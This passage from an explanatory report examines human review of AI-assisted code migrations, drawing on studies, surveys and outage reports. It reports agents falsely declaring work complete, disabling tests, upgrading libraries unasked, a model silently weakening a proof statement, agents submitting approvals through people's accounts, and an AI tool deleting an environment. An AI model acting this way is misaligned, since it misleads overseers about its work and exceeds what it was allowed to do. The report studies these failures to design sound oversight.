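|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 7 | 66.9% |
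| Over 50,000 | 11 | 15.3% |

All but one of the 84 translations built successfully, so the build missed nearly all the failures. Some translations failed because of a single small mistake. In a program that counts lines of code, for example, an error of one in the count made 96% of the tests fail. Many of the larger translations were incomplete. Taskwarrior, a program for managing to-do lists, has more than 52 commands, and the agents typically wrote 10 to 12 of them. The agents had four hours for each program but used 16 to 39 minutes on average.

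The larger programs also needed more specialised knowledge, such as how to do symbolic mathematics, so the fall wasn't due to size alone. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are now about a year old. Bun was ported only a few months later. The port was larger than any of these programs and passed Bun's whole test suite, but its agents could run the tests and Sumner kept correcting the process. The 15.3% figure is therefore better evidence of how models perform in short, unsupervised attempts without the project's tests than of what they can port.

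Newer models still stop early. Zeng and colleagues found that only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In one migration, an agent upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the program handled two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original program, noticed the difference and undid it. Comparing the result with the original program gives much better evidence of completion than the agent's own report.

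### A compiler proof from start to finish

One project left a detailed record of where a person stepped in. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that part of a compiler preserves the behaviour of programs. That part names every intermediate result, so `f (g x)` becomes `let y = g x in f y`. A program called Rocq checked every step of the proof. Human experts had already proved a similar result for another part of the compiler, and the model could use their proof as a template.

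The first attempt started from about 1,200 lines of an unfinished proof that Paraskevopoulou had abandoned months before. The model made some progress, then kept trying similar approaches that failed. Paraskevopoulou started again on a new branch and told the model to follow the structure of the finished proof. This worked, although the clearer instruction may have helped as much as the fresh start.

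The model began the new attempt by writing the statements it would have to prove. Its main statement omitted the condition that the result must hold whatever code runs next. Without this condition, a result about one part of a program can't be used to prove anything about a larger program that contains it. Paraskevopoulou pointed out the omission, and the model corrected the statement. The correction took little work because the model had not yet proved any of the theorem's 13 cases.

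Midway through the work, the model went through those cases and marked the gaps with "admits", placeholders that Rocq temporarily accepts. Bun's stubbed functions also compiled without being implemented, but admits are labelled, so they are easy to find later. The last two gaps in the main proof rested on a false assumption that two variables could never be the same, and the model repaired this too.

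Three smaller parts followed. The table shows how often the model ran Rocq's compiler on each part. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Part of the proof | Lines | Compiler runs | Runs per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | 4,755 | 515 | 11 |
| Different choices of variable names | 1,914 | 141 | 7 |
| Link to the compiler's actual code | 864 | 132 | 15 |
| Results for whole programs | 250 | 28 | 11 |

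The link to the compiler's code was conceptually the simplest part, but it needed the most compiler runs relative to its length. The model copied the old proof and fixed the errors one at a time instead of adapting the argument. Paraskevopoulou suggests that the prompt may have caused this, because it asked for "a similar file". Paraskevopoulou corrected two commands by hand in the last ten lines. The step probably went badly because of the instruction, not because it came late.

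The most serious mistake took longer to find. The model was supposed to prove that programs that run forever still do so after the transformation. The standard method fails here because the transformation can reduce the number of steps a program takes. The model weakened the statement by removing a limit and did not report the problem. Rocq accepted the proof because the weaker statement was true. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only while working on the results for whole programs. The finished proof covers only programs that stop.

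Even a strict check can therefore detect a mistake late if the model can edit the material being checked. An approved statement needs the same protection from edits as an approved task list.

The number of human prompts rose from one on the first day to 50 on the fifth. Most of the 50 came after the main results were complete, when Paraskevopoulou and the model were discussing the part about programs that run forever, so the rise doesn't show that the last steps needed the most help.

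### Where to put a review: an illustration

A team that knows roughly how often each step fails can estimate where a review would save the most time. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Chance of success | Hours | Hours of later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the replacement rule | 0.95 | 1 | 6 |
| 2. Edit the files | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Repair the build and tests | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
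| 4. Prepare the pull requests | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 67%. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps were correct, so this result doesn't depend on how an error in one step affects later ones.

Suppose a reviewer examines one finished step and catches 80% of its errors, and a complete check at the end finds all the others. The team has to repeat a faulty step whenever it finds the error, so an early review saves only the later work that would be wasted:

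average saving = chance of an error × 0.8 × hours of later work

A review after step 2 saves an average of 0.20 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48 hours, or about 29 minutes, per run. A review after step 1 saves about 14 minutes, and one after step 3 saves about 5. These estimates ignore the few runs with errors in more than one step. A 20-minute review is therefore worthwhile only after step 2. An error in step 1 wastes twice as much later work as one in step 2, but it is only a quarter as likely. If step 1 failed 10% of the time instead of 5%, a review after it would save as much time as one after step 2.

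The answer changes if the final check is weak. Suppose it catches only half of the errors that reach it, and each error it misses takes 20 hours to find and repair after release. A review after step 2 would then prevent an escaped error in 0.20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8% of runs, saving an average of 96 minutes per run. It would also save 14 minutes of later work in the runs where the final check would have caught the error.

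| Review after | Saving with a complete final check | Saving with a weak final check |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 14 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Step 2 | 29 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Step 3 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Step 4 | 0 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the final check is weak, a 20-minute review is worthwhile after each of the first three steps. Step 3 matters more than step 1 in this case, because it produces more errors and most of the harm comes from errors that the final check misses. Bloomberg's Python migration was closer to this case, while its C++ migration was closer to the case with a complete check.

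Reviewing all four steps together at the end would save no time if the final check were complete. With the weak check, it would save almost three hours if the reviewer still caught 80% of the errors. That rate is probably optimistic, because a wrong assumption is easier to spot in a short plan than in a thousand finished edits.

It also makes sense to improve the automated checks before adding a review. If the final check is complete, an automated check right after step 2 that caught half of the errors would save 18 minutes per run without using any of the reviewer's time. Adding a review after that check would save only another 14 minutes.

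A team can replace the invented figures with real ones by recording which step caused each failure and which check found it. It could also run a few later steps from code that a person has corrected, to see how often they fail without inherited errors. The reviewer's 80% is harder to estimate, because nobody can count the errors a reviewer missed until something else finds them. The team could measure it by planting some known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

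## How developers review AI-made changes

Most of the evidence about human checkpoints comes from asking the developers who review the changes. Records of their reviews match their answers on some points but not others.

### Directors and reviewers in 2024

*Evaluating Human-AI Partnership for LLM-based Code Migration* (M, Omidvar-Tehrani and Anubhai, 2024) is an early Amazon study of people reviewing a model's migrations. In it, 11 developers used Amazon Q Code Transformation, a tool that moved programs from Java 8 to Java 17. Each developer spent 20 to 40 minutes comparing the old and new versions of an unfamiliar open-source project. Only some of the migrated projects compiled.

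The developers wanted to be both directors and reviewers. As directors, they would tell the model what kind of migration to make before it started. One wanted the smallest change that worked, while another also wanted the tool to use Java 17's new features. As reviewers, they would check and correct the result, holding it to the same standard as a colleague's code. In the study, they could only review, because the tool had finished the migration before they saw it.

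M and colleagues then proposed a trust framework that divides a model's results into four outcomes, and they suggested how a tool could help with each.

| Model's result | Example from the interviews | How the tool could help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with invented details | One developer trusted the result for the whole session and tried in vain to debug the errors | Make the invention easy to recognise |
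| Correct but incomplete | One found conflicting advice online about a library version, abandoned the model's changes and started again, then concluded that they had been right | Explain each change and link to the evidence |
| Plausible, with a hidden fault | One warned that the code might compile and pass its tests but use a library version with a known security flaw | List the security checks that the code has passed |
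| Correct | One would still double-check everything | Make checking faster |

A reviewer doesn't know in advance whether the model's result is right. One developer trusted a wrong result and another rejected a right one. Five others also gave up on the review and started the upgrade from scratch, so more than half of the participants abandoned the model's work. That share would probably be lower with today's models, which are much stronger than those of 2024, and with developers who know the code.

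The developers' doubts about testing have proved better founded. In the published example of the notes they received, the tool declared the migration complete after the code compiled and mentioned no tests. One developer complained that "for all I know, it could turn off all the tests". Some of Spotify's agents later did disable unreliable tests.

### Approving code and approving actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used AI agents that run commands as well as write code. The researchers recruited 124 of them through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They received 583 submissions but removed 251 for finishing the long questionnaire in under 13 minutes, and others for reasons such as duplication. Almost two thirds of the remaining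 respondents lived in the United States. The survey's percentages are therefore a rough guide to developers in general.

Four of the results matter most for large code transformations:

- 63% required approval or a warning before an agent took a risky action.
- 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.
- 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.
- 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate.

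Only 38% said that they relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing an agent's code. At Google and Airbnb, such checks rejected many faulty edits before anyone looked at them. A developer without good checks has to find such faults by reading the code.

The survey also covered a different checkpoint, the approval of an agent's actions. Suppose an agent updating a login system asks to run a command that converts the stored expiry times. The command changes the database, but the pull request shows only the code edits. If the command is wrong, the developer who approves it may be the only person who can catch the mistake.

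Overall, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, and 67% among the rest. The difference isn't statistically significant, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The measure is broad, since often approving a single type of action without close review is enough to count. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, and some of those approvals were surely harmless.

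Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often each person had used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new code side by side, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review, including destructive commands and changes to live configuration. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If so, showing which database rows a command would change should help more than another general warning.

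### More pull requests, thinner reviews

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Of those surveyed, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This shift is good if AI tools now catch the small mistakes, but it could also mean that reviewers no longer have time for them.

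Some interviewees trusted AI review to clear up minor defects. But 47% of respondents said they now more often reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Reviewers also reported, by 49% to 26%, that more authors were unable to explain their own changes. Yet they reported, by 47% to 20%, that fewer pull request descriptions lacked necessary context. A model can write a clear description of a change that its human author doesn't understand, so a good description is now weaker evidence that the author understands the change.

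*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how review changed as output grew at another company, a mid-sized software firm. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

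Because more people were also writing code, total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. AI tools took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

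These percentages hide the growth in volume. The table combines them with the 3.1-fold increase, assuming that both cover roughly the same period.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People were commenting on more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on had almost halved. But the number of pull requests with no human review had grown ninefold. The company still merged about 85% of its pull requests, whereas owners at Bloomberg left most of the migration team's pull requests undecided.

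Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The records show only when each event happened, so it's unclear whether the extra time was spent reading or waiting.

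Public code shows a similar decline in comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. It reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests made with AI, and to 46% on the others. Part of the fall may come from longer pull requests, which lower the rate even if reviewers write as many comments on each one.

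Reviewers nevertheless say they are stricter with AI-authored changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 61.1% said they required more evidence to approve an AI-authored pull request than a human-authored one. If some doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. The AI and human versions of each question appeared on the same page, which probably encouraged people to report a difference.

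Reviewers' behaviour gives the claim some support. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports on a study of 3.52 million changes at an unnamed technology company, where AI-generated changes led to 1.92 times as many blocking discussions. This is compatible with the thinner reviews, because reviewers can be somewhat stricter with AI-made changes than with human-made ones in the same week and still give every change less attention than they did two years ago.

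### What a revert rate misses

At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly while output doubled. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that the thinner reviews did no harm.

The revert rate can stay flat while the number of faults grows. If 1,000 pull requests include 20 reverts and 2,000 include 40, the rate is 2% both times, but users may have encountered twice as many faults. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while total pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times.

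Teams also repair many faulty changes with another edit instead of undoing them, especially once other people have built on the code. He and colleagues found that bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall, but couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within two weeks of merging an AI-authored pull request, but that test would miss later fixes and those made by someone else.

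Developers also don't revert faults they haven't noticed. In the earlier Bloomberg example, a Python package with the wrong library would run normally until somebody tried to upload a report. Developers may never revert code that works but is hard to maintain.

Finally, AI-authored pull requests were less likely than others to be reverts, which undo earlier work. This doesn't show whether AI-made changes were themselves undone less often. Tracing each later fault to the edit that caused it would be more useful, and Sumner's account of four regressions in Bun came closer to doing that.

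### Directing a reviewer's attention

Reviewers who can't read everything closely have to choose what to examine. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% said they had become more selective about which parts of a pull request they examined. A tool could help them choose by checking for effects outside the edited file, where reviewers are least likely to look.

*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) tested this kind of screening on refactorings. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each refactored 150 Java files from 15 open-source projects in two ways, for a total of 1,455 complete candidates.

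Reviewers can miss a harmful change when a pull request shows only the edited file. For example, a model might split a long method into shorter ones, which makes the file easier to read, but also add an argument to a public method that other files use. Those files still call the method in the old way, and the reviewer may never see them.

The screen compared each file before and after the change and raised several kinds of flag.

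| Flag | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High risk from changed public interfaces or dependencies | 1,365 | 93.8% |
| Possible change in behaviour | 290 | 19.9% |
| At least one caller that appears broken | 106 | 7.3% |

Only eight candidates counted as low risk, so the high-risk flag is almost useless for deciding what to read. One of its rules applies when a file's imports and other dependencies change in at least five places, which can easily happen in a harmless refactoring. Of the 65 candidates with conclusive test results, 60 passed, and 50 of those had the high-risk flag. Even if all five failures were also flagged, about nine in ten of the high-risk candidates with conclusive results passed.

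The two narrower flags are more promising. Together they cover 290 to 396 candidates (20% to 27% of the total), depending on how much they overlap. A reviewer could start with these candidates, and the tool could show each affected caller beside the edit. Google's sorted list in the ID migration had a similar benefit.

It would make sense to compile the code first, because a Java compiler finds most broken callers without taking any of the reviewer's time. Waseem and colleagues didn't compile the candidates. Their screen also matched text patterns rather than working out the exact type of each value, so it probably missed some problems and flagged some code that had none.

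The reviewer could then concentrate on changes that compile but may behave differently. For example, many Java programs use the label `@Transactional` to make a group of database updates succeed or fail together. If a model removes the label, the code still compiles, and a test that never interrupts the updates will pass. The behaviour flag is meant for changes like this and for changes to conditions and error handling.

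A team needs to check any such filter against results, for example by recording which flags identified real faults and reading a random sample of unflagged edits. The rates from this study won't transfer directly, because Waseem and colleagues chose files that other code was likely to depend on. They treat the flags as a way to set priorities, not as proof of defects.

### How many defects do reviewers catch?

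The most direct experiment would be to plant known defects in AI-written changes and count how many of the defects reviewers find. Most of the available experiments measure something slightly different.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 practitioners review four Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a language model. Each part had the label for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but their pattern of eye movements was no more thorough. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

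Other experiments tested whether labelling code as human-written or AI-written changes reviewers' decisions, with mixed results. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes 125 people, 111 of them master's students, choosing between fixes for security flaws. It reports that when participants learned that a model had written the fix they had chosen, they turned away from it, whatever its technical merit. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

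Of these studies, the experiment by Singh and others comes closest to measuring missed defects, and its result is plausible. It suggests that simpler changes would help reviewers more than an "AI-generated" label. The label may still be useful as a warning that the author may not have read every line.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant doesn't obviously solve the problem either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. Yet in the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and 68% thought it had made them faster. Newer tools may be better, but finding more minor problems could also make a review feel more thorough than it is. Respondents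 who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up.

If a migration team plants errors to measure its own reviewers, it should choose ones that get past its automated checks, because reviewers seldom see errors those checks catch. The uncorrected bit shift in Google's toy shop example would be a good choice, as would a missing `@Transactional` annotation. The team should count serious and minor errors separately, since a reviewer who finds ten awkward variable names may still miss an edit that corrupts stored data.

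## Human approval as a safeguard: outages, records and objections

After a faulty change causes an outage, a company's natural response is to require another approval. In March 2026, the press reported that Amazon was doing this for its online store. Amazon denied part of the reports, but they are useful for comparing ways to decide which changes need a second person's approval.

### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

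Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, as Roytburg reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). The worst lasted about six hours and stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices. A briefing note for a staff meeting on the problem listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a "trend of incidents", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

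Amazon gave Fortune a different account, reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). It said that only one incident discussed at the meeting was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it did not require the senior sign-off. In a public statement, Amazon said that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

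The accounts are partly compatible. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change and record it in an approval tool. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, but a rule covering every change to these systems would not contradict that denial. The two accounts do contradict each other on the senior sign-off. The briefing note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, but the published evidence doesn't settle this.

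The outages also don't show that AI made Amazon's software less reliable. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, argues that the right comparison is with the human error rate. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper reports how many similar incidents were caused by changes made without AI.

### Choosing which changes need a second person

The reported rules choose changes in three different ways. The senior sign-off combines the first two, and the 90-day reset uses the third.

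| Choose changes by | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A junior engineer doesn't know how the system tends to fail | Senior engineers also make mistakes, and there are too few of them to read everything |
| Use of AI | Only some changes involve AI, and those fail more often | The rule covers nearly everything once most engineers use AI |
| Possible damage | The team knows which systems matter most | A change to a minor system can break an important one |

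The one incident that Amazon links to AI shows how hard the second rule is to apply. An engineer took advice from an AI tool, but no model wrote the code. A rule for AI-written code would have missed the change, and a rule for AI-assisted code would have caught it only if the engineer had mentioned the advice. The broader rule would also soon cover almost every change. In October, Terkowitz told Amazon's engineers that AI would be at the centre of software engineering whatever the best practices turned out to be (*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, 2026).

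Possible damage seems the best of the three. In the earlier `utcnow()` example, a senior engineer who edits the login system's expiry check by hand needs a reviewer more than a junior engineer who has a model update log timestamps. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, similarly advises pausing only an agent's high-risk actions, warning that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals".

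But requiring a second reviewer does little if people can skip the review. NDTV reports that an incident on 2 March, to which Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed, led to about 120,000 lost orders. The outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, and it came from a change that somebody had released without using the formal documentation and approval process. The release software should therefore block any change that has no approval.

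Limits on access can help too. The Financial Times had earlier reported that engineers let an AI tool called Kiro change an AWS system in December 2025. The tool deleted and recreated the system's environment, which interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI, and says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access, a rule that would apply equally to changes made by people.

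### Approvals that an agent submitted

Even an approval rule that nobody can skip ensures only that an approval exists. Farrag and Saber noted that the approval doesn't record what the approver read or understood. A study from October suggests that it may not even show that a person made the decision.

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software for investment funds. Manji is its technical lead and works with two other engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls, and clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents. It therefore required every change to the main code to have a passing test run and approval from someone other than its author.

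Between 3 and 16 October, people and agents merged 263 changes under this rule, not counting routine updates by a dependency bot. Every change had a valid approval and a passing check. But for 71, or 27%, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through a person's account. Of those 71, 57 also showed signs that an agent had helped write them. The record looked the same as it would have if one person had written the change and another had approved it. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product.

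Manji had decided some of those 71 cases and had an agent pass the decisions on, but had left the others to the agent's judgement. Nobody recorded which were which, so it is now impossible to find out.

The other 192 merges aren't a clean comparison group either. One of the two engineers told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then validated the findings and decided whether to approve. A human did make the decision, but an auditor might reasonably have assumed that the approver had read the code.

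Bashi AI is a very small company, so its share of agent-submitted approvals is weak evidence about the share elsewhere. The uncertainty about what an approval means is not limited to Bashi AI. Manji notes that since September, GitHub has allowed its own AI reviewer to submit approvals that count towards a project's required number. When an AI reviewer approves under its own name, the record at least correctly identifies who approved the change.

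### What records would show

A team needs to record more than the approver's name to show that a person reviewed a change. The table adapts Manji's recommendations, most of which the company had not yet tried.

| Question | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Did a person decide? | An approval from an identity that no agent can use |
| Which version did the person approve? | The exact revision, which must match the one merged |
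| Did the tests pass first? | The result and finishing time of the required test run on that revision |
| What did the person check? | A note of what the reviewer read, ran or left to tools |
| Did the approval have conditions? | A request for changes that blocks the merge until somebody meets them |

The first row matters most. Agents need their own identities, and only approvals from people should count towards the rule. Agents shouldn't have permission to change the rule. An agent's note that a person had approved would be much weaker evidence, because it comes from the party whose work needs approval.

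The last row comes from two real cases. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two changes on the condition that somebody first fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went into the main code without the condition being met. In a large migration, a change approved with a comment such as "fine once the stored times are converted" could easily be merged without the conversion.

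Even a full set of these records can't prove that the reviewer paid attention. The note on what the person checked comes closest, especially if it includes a result that someone else can reproduce, such as "restored last month's sessions and logged in with three of them". Counting reviews is a poor substitute for such a note. Terkowitz calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" as measures of engineers' work, although they have so far tracked results fairly well at Amazon.

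### The case for ending routine human review

If approvals often provide so little assurance, a team might do better to drop most of them. Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues for this in *The End of Code Review*, which synthesises earlier evidence and reports no new data. He says agents can now serve the four traditional aims of code review more cheaply: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing.

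His main target is the arrangement in which an agent writes the code and a person must review it. He makes two objections:

- It gives little assurance. Model-written code can look right and still contain subtle errors, which a person reading the edits on a screen is badly placed to notice. Careful checking takes so much effort that reviewers approve code because it looks correct and the tests pass.
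- It doesn't scale. Agents produce more changes, but reviewers don't gain any hours. The queue grows, and people under pressure to clear it review less carefully.

Monperrus adds that reviewing takes 10% to 15% of developers' time at large organisations and can delay a change by a day or more. He also cites research at Microsoft which concluded that human reviews seldom caught deep logic errors even before agents wrote much code. He would therefore have an independent agent review each change. People would step in when the agent was uncertain or the risk was high, and would still approve new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

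The argument about scale is largely right, as the thinner reviews at the company He and colleagues studied suggest. Some people responsible for security also no longer trust constant supervision. The Next Web, a technology news site, quotes Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security as saying that having a person in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard".

But a shortage of reviewers is a reason to be selective about what they review, and Monperrus does keep people for high-risk changes. The practical disagreement is therefore about which changes need human review. He says an agent can sign off alone on changes such as refactors and dependency updates, which would include many code transformations. The possible damage would be a better test here too, because the kind of change is a poor guide to its risk. For example, replacing `utcnow()` looks like routine maintenance, but it could log out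 every user of a service.

### Errors that tests and reviewing agents miss

The evidence that agents can replace human reviewers is weaker than the evidence that human review is under strain. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in Python projects and succeed if the project's tests pass. Good results show that agents can write code that passes tests. But reviewers are most useful for catching errors that tests don't cover, and SWE-bench provides little evidence of how well agents handle those.

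One of the two engineers at Bashi AI said their review had mattered when they found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine, although it had passed on the company's servers. The other said reviews helped when the reviewer compared a change with something outside the edits, such as values at the boundary of what the program should accept. Both thought a review added little if the reviewer only read the edits or repeated what the automated checks had shown.

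This partly supports Monperrus. An agent can run a test five times or try boundary values, and should probably do so before a person looks. It is harder to replace a reviewer who knows what results to expect, for example that a borrower's debt can't have halved in a week. A model may lack that knowledge because nobody has written it down, or may find an old version of it, as apparently happened with Amazon's wiki.

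Monperrus accepts that reviewing agents may overlook the same faults as the agents that wrote the code. He suggests using several models and requiring them to agree. How much this helps depends on how far their blind spots overlap. The following figures are invented:

- One reviewing agent misses 20% of defects. Half of these are blind spots shared by every copy of the model, and the rest are chance misses.
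- A second copy would find most of the chance misses but none of the blind spots. The two copies together would miss about 11%.
- However many copies the team added, they would always miss at least 10%.
- A person who misses 40% of defects, but whose misses are unrelated to the model's, would bring the total down to 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%.

On these numbers, adding a rather poor human reviewer helps more than adding any number of copies of the same model. Different models would have fewer missed defects in common than copies of one model, so they might do as well as the person. An experiment could settle this by giving people and several models code with the same planted defects and recording which ones each missed. Until someone does that for real migrations, Monperrus's conclusion that mandatory human review is no longer worth the effort is premature except for low-risk changes.

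Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict. Language models generally aren't deterministic, and Bloomberg's team found that a model sorted packages inconsistently. Monperrus does acknowledge that there is no complete defence against somebody hiding text in a change to mislead the agent that reviews it. Such attacks matter more for public projects than for a company migrating its own code, although companies import plenty of public code.

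### Responsibility and shared understanding

Two other replies would still apply even if agents found every defect. The first is that when a change does harm, somebody has to answer for it, explain the decision and have the authority to undo it. An agent can't do this. Monperrus agrees that automated approval can leave a gap in accountability, but he argues that ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, with people handling the cases that agents flag.

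He is right that responsibility doesn't require reading every line. Sumner didn't read every line of Bun's port, but he took responsibility for it, and people knew whom to blame or thank. But the responsible person must have made a real decision. The name of a migration's owner on the record is meaningful if the owner approved the plan, chose the checks and kept the power to stop the release, but much less so if an agent submitted the approval and the owner can't remember the change.

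The second reply is that review helps people understand the code. The research that Monperrus cites against human review also found that the main value of review was in sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain. He proposes that agents write explanations whenever somebody needs one, and that teams use pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations they had during review. That could work, but a team that drops reviews to save time may also skip the replacements.

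There is some evidence that using coding agents reduces people's understanding of the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. When the participants later had to extend the code without an agent, they lost most of their early advantage. The experiment concerned writing code rather than reviewing it, and developers will usually have an agent available. Still, after a migration, the owning team has to diagnose faults in code it didn't write, and review may be the only time anyone on the team looks at it.

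A team can learn from a thousand similar edits without reading them all. One person could go through a few typical files with the owners and explain the new pattern and its exceptions. This would teach them more than approving forty pull requests in a hurry.

### Control when agents write and review

Ferris and Bonilla studied a case in which human code review was never an option. A woman without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build and run a healthcare practice's software, which handled scheduling and payroll and helped with clinical notes. One agent wrote the code, and another reviewed it in a fresh session that didn't include the first agent's conversation. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the woman twice and compared her answers with six months of project records.

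She kept control of four things:

1. The intended outcome. She described each feature and approved or revised the proposed approach before an agent wrote any code.
2. The evidence. She tried the result in staging, a private copy of the system, and questioned the tests as well as the code.
3. The agents' permissions. The agents could use test data but had no access to production data.
4. The release. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval.

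She also decided which lessons the agents would carry from one session to the next. This is a useful human checkpoint in a migration that runs for weeks, because a wrong lesson could affect every later file, much like a bad entry in Bun's porting guide.

This worked best for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly. It was less reliable for hidden work, where she depended on reports from other software. Several monitors showed that parts of the backup process had run but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if 80 of 100 checks had passed and the other 20 had never run.

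The worst incident came from a monitor that could act on its own results. It misclassified a legitimate long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the system. Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions about checks from these failures: does the check observe the real outcome, is there evidence that it ran, do missing results stay visible, and could a wrong result immediately cause harm?

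A migration team can ask the same questions about its resumption points. Somebody should restore the saved state on a spare machine, check that the program runs, and confirm that a failed save would stop the next step, because a log entry that reads "state saved" is not enough evidence that the save worked.

The operator handled tests in a similar way. She asked for targeted failures to be recreated to confirm that the tests caught them, because "I don't trust a test just because it passes." A person can ask for this without being able to read the code. The researchers also compared the project's checks with 84 items drawn from public security standards and found that at least one check already covered 69 of them (82%). That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the checks work.

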